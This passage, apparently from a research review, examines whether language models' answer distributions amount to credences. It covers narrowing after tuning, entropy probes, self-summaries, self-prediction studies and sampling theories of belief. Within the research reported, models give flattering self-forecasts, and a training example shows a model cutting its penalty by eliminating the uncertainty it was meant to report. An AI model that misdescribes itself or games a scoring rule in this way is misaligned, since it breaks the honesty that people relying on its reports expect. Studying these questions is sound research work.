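| Base model | 0.236 |
| After imitation | 0.321 |
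| After preference training | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning with checkable answers | 0.442 |

A model that always gave one of the target's most probable answers would have a distance of 0.54 on these five targets, so the final version had lost much but not all of its spread. The base version was already a poor sampler. Further training on ordinary text doesn't seem to cause the loss. Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained on trillions more tokens of such text, scored 0.168, against 0.203 for its base model and 0.540 for the instruction-tuned version.

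The base models received three worked examples in the prompt and the tuned ones received a plain request in chat format, which could explain part of the gap. A second experiment avoids this problem by keeping the prompt the same. Jang and colleagues added various fractions of the difference between the tuned and base weights to the base model. For Qwen2.5, the distance rose from 0.198 with none of the difference added to 0.459 with all of it, and to 0.519 with 125% of it.

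The narrowing after imitation needs a separate explanation, since imitation uses the same loss as training on text. The loss still rewards the model for matching frequencies, but now it must match those in the example answers. If the people or models that wrote the examples usually gave one clear, conventional answer, a model that matched them perfectly would also have a narrow spread.

GPT-4o did far better when it could describe the distribution in a single reply. Its mean distance from the target was 0.52 with a plain request for one draw, and between 0.43 and 0.52 across eight ways of asking. The distance fell to 0.03 when the model listed 20 example draws or stated the probabilities. But the prompt already contained the target, so stating the probabilities was close to copying them. Listing 20 draws takes more than copying, but the lists for each target had almost the same order every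 time, and those for the coin alternated between heads and tails, so the model had constructed sequences with the right proportions. Its errors were large again when the list had only one entry.

Describing public opinion is harder because the prompt doesn't contain the answer. The researchers tested GPT-4o on 100 questions from American opinion surveys. When it answered each question as 100 different people, each briefly described in the prompt, the pooled answers had a mean distance of 0.46 from the real survey results. When it estimated the distribution of responses directly, the mean distance was 0.22. The researchers also tested 100 combinations of question and described person 50 times each, and 57 gave the same answer every time. A real person with a settled opinion would also keep giving the same answer, so this consistency isn't wrong in itself, but the combined answers of the 100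 simulated people don't resemble the public's.

The survey result shows that a tuned model can have information about a distribution that its repeated answers don't reproduce, but not that the model can describe its own beliefs. A pollster may know that 46% of voters expect a recession without having a credence of 0.46 that one is coming. Likewise, a model's estimate of how many Americans hold an opinion isn't its confidence that the opinion is true. Jang and colleagues make no claims about factual recall. In Farquhar and colleagues' 2024 tests, instruction-tuned models' answers to factual questions still varied enough to help predict errors.

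The amount of narrowing also differs between tuned models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 47 in all 200 calls for a random number, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 returned 59 different numbers, and its most common answer, 73, came up in only 11% of calls. So a vote share of 100% may mean something different for each model, even at the same temperature.

### Settling on a topic before the first word

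Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that narrowing is strongest when a tuned model continues its own text. They had five large tuned models write answers to the same 20 prompts, then measured each model's token entropy while it processed its own answers and those of the other four. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own text, where they report it was generally three to four times lower than on text from other sources. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B showed no such difference. In OLMo-3, the effect appeared after imitation training, but only for text in the assistant's part of the conversation. Preference training extended it to other positions.

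Repeated answers can differ in meaning even when token entropy is low, because a single uncertain token can determine what a long answer is about. G. and Lindsey therefore also compared the meanings of answers. They drew 50 answers at temperature 1 to each of eight open requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". For every request, the tuned model's answers covered fewer topics than the base model's, and a larger share were about the most common topic. They describe the tuned model as committing to a topic before its first output token.

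A model can have chosen its topic before sampling begins only if nearly all its answers to the prompt share that topic. Before the first random draw, the network does the same computation every time it processes the same prompt. If the model writes about pizza in 60% of its answers and sushi in 40%, the draws must determine which topic each answer covers. The model could still have a strong preference for one topic before the first draw.

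Two further experiments support the idea that the prompt alone creates such a preference. When the researchers began the tuned model's answer with "Haggis is", the rest of the answer had higher entropy after the open request for a food than after a request to describe haggis. In the base model, entropy was higher after the request to describe haggis. The researchers also asked the tuned model whether someone else had written the start of its answer. They could make it answer yes, even when it had picked the topic itself, by replacing its stored activity for the user's prompt with activity from a different prompt. The model seems to compare the topic of the answer with something it computed while processing the prompt.

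Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Predicting vs. Acting* that tuning might narrow the spread of answers because predicting what it will write later helps a model write a long, coherent answer. They drew 100 answers to each of 80 prompts and found that models tuned on human feedback reused long phrases across answers. On average, the most common ten-word sequence for a prompt appeared in 60% of the answers. On their own text, these models gave the top token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for base models.

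All eight of G. and Lindsey's requests allow many good answers, so the experiments show that tuning narrows the range of answers a model gives when it is indifferent between them. A model that always writes about pizza does not have high credence that pizza is the correct food. A separate test would be needed to show whether tuned models settle as early on one answer to a factual question they are unsure about.

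G. and Lindsey also looked inside Llama for representations of entropy. They averaged the network's activity over tokens with similar entropy and found that the averages formed an orderly curve, so an observer could estimate the entropy from the activity. But many of these representations had little causal effect. Pushing the activity along the curve for the next token's entropy, over a range of 0.93 nats, changed the actual entropy by only 0.04 nats in chats. Pushing a representation of surprise, meaning how unlikely the latest token had been, did change the entropy substantially.

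### Whether uncertainty survives the tuning

Suppose a base model names Graz in 60% of its answers to the birthplace question, and its tuned version names Graz every time. One interpretation is that tuning has hidden uncertainty that still exists elsewhere in the model. The other is that tuning has changed what the model is disposed to assert, and there is no further fact about how uncertain it is.

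Comparing the internals of the base and tuned versions gives some evidence for the first reading. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) copied internal activations between true and false statements, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", to find where the network encodes facts. In Llama 3.1 8B, the resulting maps for the two versions correlated at 0.98 or more, and the direction that separates true from false statements was also very similar. Much of what the model learned about facts therefore survives tuning. But this direction separates clear truths from clear falsehoods, so its survival doesn't show that the tuned model retains a confidence of 0.6 in a doubtful claim.

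*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring degrees of confidence. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of reasoning models just before the final answer. On questions about less familiar people and things, the classifier's calibration error for Qwen3 14B was 0.014, compared with 0.529 for the model's stated confidence. So the network contains information about its likely accuracy that its statements don't convey. However, the classifier learned what counts as 60% from 10,000 trivia questions whose answers the researchers had graded. It mostly recognised which questions the model could answer. When the model gave different answers to the same question, the classifier was no better than answer frequency at picking the right one.

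*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found that training a model to state its confidence mainly sharpened structure already present in the pretrained model. Narrowing the spread of answers can also preserve information about errors. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), tuning made DeepSeek-Coder more certain about programs that failed their tests, yet its uncertainty separated failures from successes slightly better than before, though the AUROC was still only about 0.57.

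The experiments on ownership fit the second reading better. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answer to the same question, either as the model's own or as the user's. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's. The researchers recommend presenting it as the user's because the confidence is then better calibrated. Someone who accepts the first reading could say that this removes the model's habit of standing by its answers. But better calibration doesn't show that the number is the model's real credence. The researchers also presented all four options in turn, so the models hadn't chosen most of these answers. Confidence may simply depend on the role in which the answer appears, with no single hidden value behind both numbers.

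Li and colleagues give another reason to doubt that tuning changes a base model only superficially. They trained tuned models on ordinary text again, and these still predicted text less well than base models given the same extra training. But a model could lose some of its ability to predict text without changing how confident it is about birthplaces.

The second reading is too strong if it implies that a model that always gives the same answer has no uncertainty. A model could answer "Graz" every time and still refuse a bet worth taking only if Graz has at least a 90% chance of being right. A behaviourist would count that refusal as evidence of a lower credence, and a mentalist could look for the inner state that caused it. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that the bets and decisions of highly capable models are often consistent enough to be analysed this way. The first reading makes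 the further claim that the uncertainty behind the bets is the same uncertainty that the base model's answers displayed.

To test that claim, a researcher could collect factual questions that a tuned model always answers the same way, but for which its base version gives that answer in anywhere from 50% to 100% of samples. The questions should be equally hard by some outside standard. If the tuned model accepted worse odds where the base model's share was higher, it would have kept some information from the old answer distribution. If it accepted the same odds on every question, tuning would have removed that uncertainty and not just hidden it. Even a positive result wouldn't show whether the model had kept doubt about where the person was born or only a trace of how often texts name Graz.

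## Whether a model can predict its own answers without sampling

Suppose a model would name Graz in 60% of a very large number of answers to the birthplace question. This could be true in two ways. The network may compute an internal state that represents the 60% while it processes the question, before any answer is sampled, so that sampling reveals something already in the model. Or the 60% may be only a disposition, as with a loaded die that lands on six 40% of the time although nothing inside it represents that number. Mentalists hold that a credence is a real state that helps to cause behaviour, so a mentalist who wants to identify answer frequencies with credences needs the internal state to exist.

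When a single token settles the answer, the model's internal state certainly contains its distribution over answers. If the model can only reply "Graz" or "Vienna", the token probabilities it computes from the question are that distribution, and a researcher who can read them does not need to sample. It is less clear whether the model represents the distribution when an answer spans many tokens, because the network computes probabilities for one token at a time and need not compute the probabilities of complete answers.

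To test whether a model can predict its own answers without sampling, researchers have trained small predictors on models' internal activity, or asked models to summarise their possible answers or forecast their own behaviour.

### Forecasting the end of a long chain of reasoning

If a model writes a chain of reasoning $r$ before it gives an answer $a$ to a question $x$, the probability of the answer is a sum over every chain it could write:

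$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} p(r \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, r)$$

Kossen, Han and colleagues note in *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) that the number of possible token sequences grows exponentially with length. Even with only two choices at each of 100 points, there would be about $10^{30}$ sequences.

A sum over a huge number of possibilities can have a shortcut. There are about $10^{30}$ possible sequences of 100 coin tosses, but a short formula gives the probability of exactly 50 heads (8%). Whether a shortcut exists for a chain of reasoning depends on the problem. Prediction is easy if the question is familiar and nearly every chain ends in an answer the network could have given at once. But if the answer depends on 20 calculations, each using the result of the last, the network usually can't predict the result before carrying them out. The network processes the question in a fixed number of layers,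 whereas writing a chain of 500 tokens runs the whole network 500 times, with all the earlier results available in the text.

Forecasting how much the answers will vary can be easier than forecasting the answers themselves. Suppose a calculation takes 20 steps, the model has a 2% chance of a slip at each step, and different slips lead to different wrong answers. The model then gives the right answer in $0.98^{20}$, or 67%, of samples. A predictor that recognised the length of the calculation, and had learned how often the model slips, could forecast this share without computing the answer. Such a forecast wouldn't be a credence in any particular answer. A predictor that only forecasts semantic entropy may therefore have learned to recognise kinds of questions, and forecasting the probabilities of particular answers is a harder test.

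The experiments are consistent with this. The adapters that Nakkiran and colleagues trained to predict answer distributions did badly when the original model reasoned step by step. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict properties of their own replies. When the replies were long, the models did no better than always guessing the most common result, for example when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of the main character in a story. Binder and colleagues suggest that a network probably can't simulate a long reply in a single pass.

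### Predictors trained on internal activity

A semantic entropy probe is a simple classifier that reads one vector of a network's internal activity and predicts whether the model's answers to the question will vary a lot or a little. Kossen and colleagues built their probes as follows:

1. They recorded the network's activity at one layer and one token, either the last token of the question or a token at the end of one written answer.
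2. They drew ten answers to the same question at temperature 1 and computed the semantic entropy.
3. They labelled each question "high" or "low", with the cutoff that made the entropies within each group as similar as possible.
4. They fitted a logistic regression, which gives each number in the vector a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability of high entropy.

Training the probe requires no answer key, and a probe that reads the last token of the question requires no samples for a new question. In tests on five models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, the AUROC for separating high from low entropy, rather than for predicting errors, was mostly between 0.7 and 0.95. It was only slightly lower when the probe read the question alone. Some of the highest values arose because the biomedical question set contained many yes-or-no questions. These have few possible answers and so tend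 to have low entropy, and the probe could do well just by recognising them.

One experiment makes it less likely that the probes only recognise kinds of questions. Kossen and colleagues took trivia questions and added passages containing the answers. The average semantic entropy of Llama 2 7B fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's predicted probability of high entropy, which had been around 0.9 for most questions, fell too. The probe had not been trained on questions with passages. But the probe was applied at the end of an answer the model had already written, so the experiment doesn't show that the network had the information before it answered.

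The entropy probes also predicted errors on question sets that Kossen and colleagues had left out of the training. On these sets, with short answers from three smaller models, their AUROC was about 0.08 to 0.11 higher than that of probes trained on right and wrong answers. On familiar question sets, the two kinds were about equally good. Kossen and colleagues suggest that entropy is easier to read from a network because it is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on facts outside it. Sampling ten answers still detected errors better than either kind of probe.

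Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, try to predict the whole answer distribution. Their predictor, a small neural network, also reads the activity at the last token of the question. For each training question they drew 32 answers at temperature 1, and an embedding model turned each answer into a vector, which they compressed to 16 numbers. The predictor outputs a mixture of up to ten Gaussians, which are bell-shaped clouds of probability in the space of answer vectors. If $h$ is the network's activity and $z_1, \dots, z_{32}$ are the answer vectors, training maximises

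$$\frac{1}{32}\sum_{s=1}^{32} \ln q(z_s \mid h)$$

averaged over questions, so the predictor learns to put its clouds where the sampled answers fall. The method needs no answer key and no grouping rule, although the embedding model still determines which answers lie close together. To measure how spread out the predicted distribution is, Phillips and colleagues use the order-2 Rényi entropy,

$$H_2 = -\ln \int q(z \mid h)^2\, dz$$

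which, unlike Shannon entropy, has an exact formula for such mixtures. With separate groups in place of clouds, the integral becomes the probability that two independent draws fall in the same group. For the birthplace groups, with shares of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, that probability is 0.42 and the entropy is 0.87 nats.

They trained the predictors on 4,000 questions and tested them on 1,000 others, for seven models with three to eight billion parameters. The table gives the average AUROC for predicting errors on trivia questions and on MMLU, a set of exam questions that they posed without the usual answer options:

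| Method | Samples per new question | Trivia | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 32 | 0.804 | 0.663 |
| Spread of the sampled answers' vectors | 32 | 0.699 | 0.647 |
| Semantic self-distillation | None | 0.708 | 0.623 |
| Semantic entropy probe | None | 0.759 | 0.628 |
| Probe trained on right and wrong answers | None | 0.771 | 0.679 |

On trivia questions, the predictor was as good at detecting errors as the spread it had learned to predict. This comparison favors the predictor, because compressing the vectors to 16 numbers discards information about the sampled answers. With 128 numbers, the AUROC of the sampled spread rose to 0.757, while the predictor's stayed at about 0.70.

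Detecting errors is also different from predicting the spread. Phillips and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the predicted entropy and the actual spread. A correlation of 1 means that both put the questions in the same order. For Ministral 8B the correlation averaged about 0.60 over different versions of the predictor, but for Qwen3 4B it was only 0.32. The Qwen predictors still had an average AUROC of 0.66 for detecting errors. They may have identified difficult questions without accurately predicting how much the model's answers would vary.

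The predicted distributions contain more information about topics than about specific answers. They usually distinguished the model's own answer from an answer to an unrelated question (AUROC 0.90 to 0.99). When Phillips and colleagues gave the predictors the four original options for each MMLU question, the option with the highest predicted probability was correct 29 to 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The models themselves answered 36 to 55% of the questions correctly without seeing any options.

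On an unfamiliar question set, the predictors' AUROC for errors was on average 0.04 to 0.05 lower than that of predictors trained on that set. For predictors trained on trivia and tested on MMLU, the drop removed more than a third of their advantage over guessing. Larger predictors barely helped, so Phillips and colleagues think the predictors are limited by reading only one vector. Reading several layers improved the results for two of three models and worsened them for the third. Phillips and colleagues also expect better results from diffusion language models, which predict the entire text at every step. They note that in an ordinary model, any belief about the final answer is implicit in a long series of token distributions.

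Both methods show that an outside predictor can get information about the spread, but they don't show that the model uses it. For example, many of the entropy representations that G. and Lindsey found in Llama had little causal effect.

### Asking a model to summarise its possible answers

If a model can use information about its own spread, it might be able to put it into words. A good summary for the birthplace question would be "Most likely Graz, but possibly Vienna". Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, developed a score called SelfReflect that measures how well such a summary matches a model's actual answers:

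1. The researchers draw 50 answers from the model.
2. They draw another answer and hide one of its words, for example "She was born in ___".
3. A second model, the judge, reads the summary and assigns probabilities to the hidden word.
4. The judge does the same again after reading the 50 answers instead of the summary.
5. The score is the distance between the two sets of probabilities, averaged over many hidden words, answers and questions.

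If the summary names only Graz, the judge will assign nearly all the probability to "Graz" as the hidden word. After reading the 50 answers, it will assign some to "Vienna" too, so the distance will be large. Lower scores are therefore better. In 94.2% of cases, a complete summary scored better than one that omitted some possibilities or details. The scores also matched people's preferences between summaries nearly as well as people agreed with each other.

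Kirchhof and colleagues used it to test 16 instruction-tuned models on three sets of 1,000 factual questions. They compared a single plain answer, made by taking the most probable token at each step, with several kinds of summary. These are the scores for the largest Qwen model, with 72 billion parameters, multiplied by 1,000:

| What the model wrote | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| One plain answer | 91 |
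| A summary of the possible answers | 94 |
| The same, after reasoning about the possibilities | 96 |
| A summary of 10 of its own sampled answers | 85 |
| A summary of 20 of its own sampled answers | 84 |

The model described its answer distribution worse when it tried to summarise the possibilities than when it gave one answer and mentioned no uncertainty. Across the 16 models, prompting for a summary helped slightly in a few cases and hurt in many others. Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning did no better. Summaries of 20 samples scored higher than the plain answer for every model except the smallest, for which the scores were equal. But a model that summarises samples in its prompt is only describing text it was given, as GPT-4o did when it restated a distribution from its prompt, and another model could do the same.

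A plain answer is hard to beat because it is the perfect summary whenever the model always gives the same answer. Kirchhof and colleagues sampled the 72-billion-parameter model's answers to 1,500 questions, and on 54% of the questions the answers all agreed. On about two-thirds of those questions (36% of the total), the summary written after reasoning offered alternatives that were not among the samples.

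These alternatives don't necessarily misrepresent the model's credences. The model was prompted for possible answers, and an answer can be possible even if the model would never give it. Instruction tuning may also have removed "Vienna" from the model's answers without making the model certain of Graz. A summary that mentions Vienna would then describe the model's credence better but its answers worse, and SelfReflect measures only how well a summary describes the answers.

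There is a little evidence on whether the alternatives were sensible. On one of the question sets, 74.1% of the summaries written after reasoning included the right answer, compared with 71.3% of plain answers, but the summaries were nearly three times as long, which gave them more chances to include it. Summaries of sampled answers were shorter than those written after reasoning, yet 76.0% of them included the right answer, so sampling seems to have found better candidates than reasoning did.

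### Forecasts of a model's own behaviour

A model could forecast its behaviour correctly just by knowing how language models usually behave. To detect self-knowledge, a researcher has to check whether the model predicts its own behaviour better than another model can.

Binder and colleagues tested this with pairs of models. They asked a model questions such as what the second character of its reply to a given prompt would be, without letting it write out the reply or any reasoning. They asked for a property of the reply so that the model couldn't succeed by just answering the original prompt. They trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and trained a second model on the same examples. On new kinds of tasks, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own replies correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's replies correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own replies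 correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. Each model predicted its own replies better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result.

Binder and colleagues also tested whether a model can predict how often it gives different answers, which is closer to measuring sampling dispersion. For example, if a model asked to name an animal replies "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, the second character is "a" in 70% of replies. When asked to forecast that character, the model should therefore also answer "a" 70% of the time. In one test with Llama, training on its own behaviour reduced the average gap between the forecast and actual percentages from 23.0 to 8.7 points, while cross-prediction training reduced it only to 21.3. The training examples contained only the most likely reply to each prompt,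 so they gave no direct information about the percentages.

This is good evidence that a network can compute a distribution over a property of a short reply before writing it. Binder and colleagues drew 20 forecasts to estimate the percentages, but a single pass over the question gives the token probabilities for a one-character forecast. But the model never output the number 70%, so a user who asked once would get "a" or "e" with no indication of how likely the other was. An animal's name is also close to the simple case where one token determines the answer.

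*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models without training them to predict themselves. They had to predict a word near the start of their own answer, forecast their verdict on an ethical dilemma, recognise which version of a prompt had led to a given text, and guess a word from clues. On average, models did better on their own behaviour than other models did (p = 0.021). The first task is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the one Binder and colleagues used, because a model can predict an early word by simply starting its answer.

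The dilemmas are more relevant to long reasoning. Naphade and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT 5.2 reason about each dilemma ten times and state a probability for each of two actions. Without letting it reason, they also asked for an immediate answer and for a forecast of the probabilities it would state after reasoning. The forecasts were much closer to the reasoned probabilities than the immediate answers were. Naphade and colleagues conclude that the model has access to its later behaviour before it reasons.

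A simpler possible explanation of the result is that asking for a forecast made the model more cautious. Naphade and colleagues measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which heavily penalises overconfident forecasts. If the reasoned probability of the first action is 0.7, an immediate answer of 0.95 has a divergence of 0.32 nats, while a forecast of 0.5 has only 0.08, although 0.5 contains no information about the outcome. In a separate experiment on Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, the forecasting prompt spread the network's attention over more of the text, which they conjecture led to a broader analysis of the dilemma. A model could do that without using any information about itself. It would help to know whether other models could forecast GPT 5.2's verdicts equally well, but GPT 5.2 was not one of the 11 models in their comparison.

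Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, used stricter controls and found almost no self-knowledge. They measured 12 model configurations on nine tests of behaviour, such as how often a model gives up a correct answer when a user objects. Each test had many conditions (in this example, different school subjects), and a good forecast had to predict in which conditions the behaviour would be more common. They then asked the models about themselves, and also about "capable AI agents in general". The table gives the average correlation with a model's actual behaviour:

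| Source of the forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a general description | 0.04 |
| The model about AI agents in general, from a general description | 0.16 |
| The model about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model about AI agents in general, after seeing them | 0.28 |
| Other models about themselves, after seeing them | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

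A model's forecasts also correlated with other models' behaviour nearly as strongly as with its own (0.25 versus 0.27). Similar behaviour across models doesn't explain this, because on some tests most of the reliably measured variation was specific to each model. Asking a model about itself mainly made the answers more flattering. Blandfort and Pawar found that forecasts a model made from the exact questions slightly improved predictions based on other models' behaviour, but this could come from reading the questions carefully.

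The studies differ partly because the models had to predict different things. Binder and colleagues mostly asked about a short reply to one prompt, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked for a rate over many situations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the network represents a property of one reply in the same pass that produces the reply, while no single pass represents such a rate. Vote share falls between the two, since it concerns one prompt but many draws. It is more like a property of one reply when the first few tokens settle the answer, and more like a rate when each answer depends on a long chain of reasoning, because it then depends on many texts that the network hasn't yet processed.

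### Training a model to state its own spread

A developer could train a model to report its vote share directly. Cacioli (2026) tried something similar with Gemma 3 4B in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*. The study sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions at a temperature of 0.7, counted the correct ones, and trained the model to state a matching confidence, from 5% if none were correct to 95% if all were.

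The planned version of the experiment failed. It used only the questions on which the most common answer was right, so nearly all the targets were high and the model learned to state high confidence whatever the question. Cacioli then trained the model on all 2,000 questions. On new questions, the AUROC of its stated confidence for detecting errors rose from 0.554 to 0.774, while a control trained on shuffled targets scored 0.501. But the trained model almost always stated either 5% or 95%, and these numbers were too extreme to be calibrated. It was right on 22% of the questions where it stated 5% and 77% of those where it stated 95%. On multiple-choice questions of a kind not used in training, the AUROC was only 0.616.

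Cacioli's training targets are based on how many of the model's sampled answers are correct, which requires an answer key, although Cacioli describes them as derived from the model's own sampling distribution and not from an outside source of correct answers. A target can therefore be low when the vote share is high. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its vote share is 100% but its target is 5%. The training therefore taught the model to predict its accuracy more than the spread of its answers.

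Targets based only on agreement would avoid this. Yu and colleagues mention two methods, FUT and RLMF, that use the consistency of sampled answers to train a model's stated confidence or hedging. These methods leave the answer distribution largely intact. Yu and colleagues' own method instead rewards answers in a way that changes the distribution, and it doesn't train any statement of confidence.

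Training the answers and the statements together could defeat the purpose. *Self-CTRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to make a model's descriptions of its behaviour match what it does, and this can change either the descriptions or the behaviour. For example, if a model refuses a request but its stated rule implies that it will comply, the match improves whether the model starts to comply or changes the rule.

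Suppose a developer applied this approach to vote share. The model states a share $v$ for Graz, then answers the question, and the penalty is $(1-v)^2$ if the answer is Graz and $v^2$ if it isn't. If the true share is $s$, the expected penalty is

$$s(1-v)^2 + (1-s)v^2$$

For a fixed $s$, the penalty is lowest when $v = s$, so the model does best by stating its true share. The penalty is then $s(1-s)$, which is 0.24 for a share of 0.6. But the model can reduce it to zero by answering "Graz" every time and stating 100%. The training would then make the statements accurate by eliminating the uncertainty they were meant to report. A developer could prevent this by keeping the original model fixed to give the answers and training a separate copy to make the statements.

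Even training that targets only the statements can change the answers. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour and found that this changed the behaviour, so the models partly described their earlier versions. In Cacioli's experiment, accuracy on trivia questions fell by 7.5 percentage points, so the ten answers used to set the targets no longer represented the trained model well.

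### Training, labels and samples

The methods differ in what they need before they can produce a forecast:

| Method | Extra training | Answer key | Samples for training | Samples for a new question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy probe | Small classifier | No | 10 per question | None |
| Semantic self-distillation | Small network | No | 32 per question | None |
| Prompted summary | None | No | None | None |
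| Summary of real samples | None | No | None | 10 or 20 |
| Self-prediction by Binder and colleagues | The model itself | No | 1 reply per prompt | None |
| Prompted forecast of behaviour | None | No | None | None |
| Stated confidence by Cacioli | The model itself | Yes | 10 per question | None |

The methods that need neither training nor samples are the least reliable. The small predictors work better, but each has to be trained on the model's sampled answers to recognize high or low spread from the network's internal state. The model may contain this information without being able to report it when asked. Training the model itself may create that ability, and success would then show that the model can learn to compute the spread, but not that it did so before training.

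A stronger test would use questions whose difficulty doesn't predict how much the model's answers vary. Naming any city in Austria is easy but may produce varied answers, while a question about a popular misconception may produce the same wrong answer every time. A researcher could train one model to state its own vote shares, with targets based only on agreement among its answers, and train a second model on the same record to predict the first model's shares. If the first model did better on such questions, it would probably be using information about itself and not just recognising hard questions. The researcher could then alter the internal activity behind the forecast. If the spread of the answers changed to match the new forecast, that activity would be part of what produces the spread. If only the forecast changed, it would be a separate estimate of the model's behaviour.

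## The theory that degrees of belief are tendencies to sample

Icard argues in *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity* that many of our credences are tendencies of the mind to produce some possibilities more often than others. This suggests that a model's 60% share for Graz could count as a credence even if it is only a disposition. The theory is about people, though, and Icard does not apply it to language models.

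### Credences as propensities

The philosopher Frank Ramsey described the degree of a belief as, roughly, how far we are prepared to act on it. Icard replaces this tendency to act with the tendency of an internal mental process to generate particular examples of things, such as rooms in a house. On this view, a person's credence that a room contains a chair is the probability that the process generates a room with a chair.

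Icard illustrates this with a small neural network, a Boltzmann machine, whose five nodes stand for a chair, a lamp, a window, a stove and a sink. Objects that usually appear together, such as a stove and a sink, have a positive weight between them, and objects that rarely do have a negative one. The network repeatedly picks a node at random and switches it on with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

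where $s$ is the sum of its weights to the nodes that are already on. After many steps, the nodes that are on make up one sampled room. If we keep "window" and "lamp" on throughout, 81% of the sampled rooms contain a chair. If we keep "stove" and "sink" on instead, 24% do. The network stores neither percentage, but its weights determine both.

Icard counts a tendency to sample as a credence only if its probabilities reflect how plausible things look to the person, respond to evidence, and combine with the person's desires to guide choices.

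### Objections and evidence

The theory answers several old objections to the idea that minds contain probabilities. One, from Gilbert Harman, is that a mind would need to store far too many of them. Five objects, each present or absent, allow 32 kinds of room and 80 conditional probabilities, and 40 objects allow over a trillion kinds of room. Icard replies that the probabilities can be implicit in a network's weights. The five-object network needs only ten weights, and a similar network for 40 objects would need 780.

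Another objection is that nobody's credence is as precise as 0.81. Icard replies that a physical tendency can have a precise value even if neither the person nor a scientist can measure it.

People's judgments also break the rules of probability. For example, they judge that more English words end in "-ing" than have "n" as their second-to-last letter, although every "-ing" word has an "n" there. The tendencies of a single internal process can't break these rules, since they are probabilities. But a person may answer the two questions from separate samples, and "-ing" words are easier to recall. Icard would then say that the person has used the samples badly, but admits this explanation is so far only a possibility.

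Some evidence comes from perception. When each eye sees a different picture, people report that they see the two alternate. Gershman and colleagues reproduced the typical timing of these switches with a sampling process much like the room network. Other evidence comes from estimates. In a classic experiment, people saw a number on a wheel and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 after the wheel showed 10, and 45 after it showed 65. A sampling process that starts from the number on the wheel and takes only a few steps would also produce estimates too close to that number.

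Asking a person to guess twice is the closest human parallel to asking a model the same question twice. Vul and Pashler found that the average of two guesses by the same person was more accurate than either guess alone, and that averaging helped more when the guesses were three weeks apart. This would make sense if each guess were a partly independent draw from what the person knows.

The brain may also represent some probabilities directly. In monkeys choosing between two targets, Yang and Shadlen found neurons whose firing rates tracked the logarithm of the odds. Icard thinks brains could use both this method and sampling.

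### Acting on a few samples

Icard describes two rules for using samples. To answer a question, a person draws a fixed number of samples and gives the most common result, breaking ties at random. To choose an action, the person samples possible states of the world, adds up the value of each action's outcomes across them, and takes the action with the highest total.

Suppose someone's internal process produces "Graz" 60% of the time and "Vienna" 40%. A friend offers a bet that wins €10 if the answer is Graz and loses €30 if it isn't. The bet loses €6 on average, so the person should refuse it. The two rules give these results:

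| Samples drawn before acting | Chance of answering "Graz" | Chance of accepting the bet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 22% |
| 10 | 73% | 17% |
| 100 | 98% | About 0.1% |

A person who acts on one sample treats it as certain, and so accepts a bad bet six times in ten. With many samples, the person nearly always gives the likelier answer and refuses the bet.

Small samples would explain a habit called probability matching. When one of two events happens on 70% of trials, people often predict it about 70% of the time, although they would be right more often if they always predicted it. Drawing one or two samples before each prediction produces this pattern. Vul and colleagues found that people behave as if they draw more samples when more is at stake.

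So even if credences are sampling tendencies, how often a person gives an answer matches their credence in it only if they draw one or two samples each time. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in "Graz" who draws ten samples would give that answer 73% of the time.

Icard also discusses cases that don't fit the theory. If a die has five red sides and one green side, an adult who has to guess the next throw will say red. Someone who drew a single sample would say green 17% of the time, and someone who drew three would still say green 7% of the time (Icard's figure of about 2% is too low). People seem to bypass sampling when the best guess is obvious.

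In other cases it is unclear which samples count. A hiker who sees a snake may immediately imagine being bitten but believe on reflection that a bite is unlikely. Icard suggests that the tendency to imagine a bite may still be a credence, because it affects what the hiker does. A hiker who kept imagining the snake reciting Shakespeare would presumably not act on the thought, so a tendency to produce a possibility isn't enough to count as a credence in it.

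### Correcting for a small sample

Someone who can recall only one throw at a coconut shy, a successful one, shouldn't conclude that they will always hit the coconut. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, propose that people correct for having so few samples. If an event occurs in $S$ of $N$ remembered or imagined cases, the person's estimate of its probability is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{S+\beta}{N+2\beta}$$

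The correction works as if the person had seen $\beta$ extra successes and $\beta$ extra failures. With $\beta = 1$, one hit in one throw gives an estimate of (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or 2/3, instead of 1. If every underlying probability is equally likely beforehand, the correction reduces the mean squared error of a one-sample estimate from 1/6 to 1/18.

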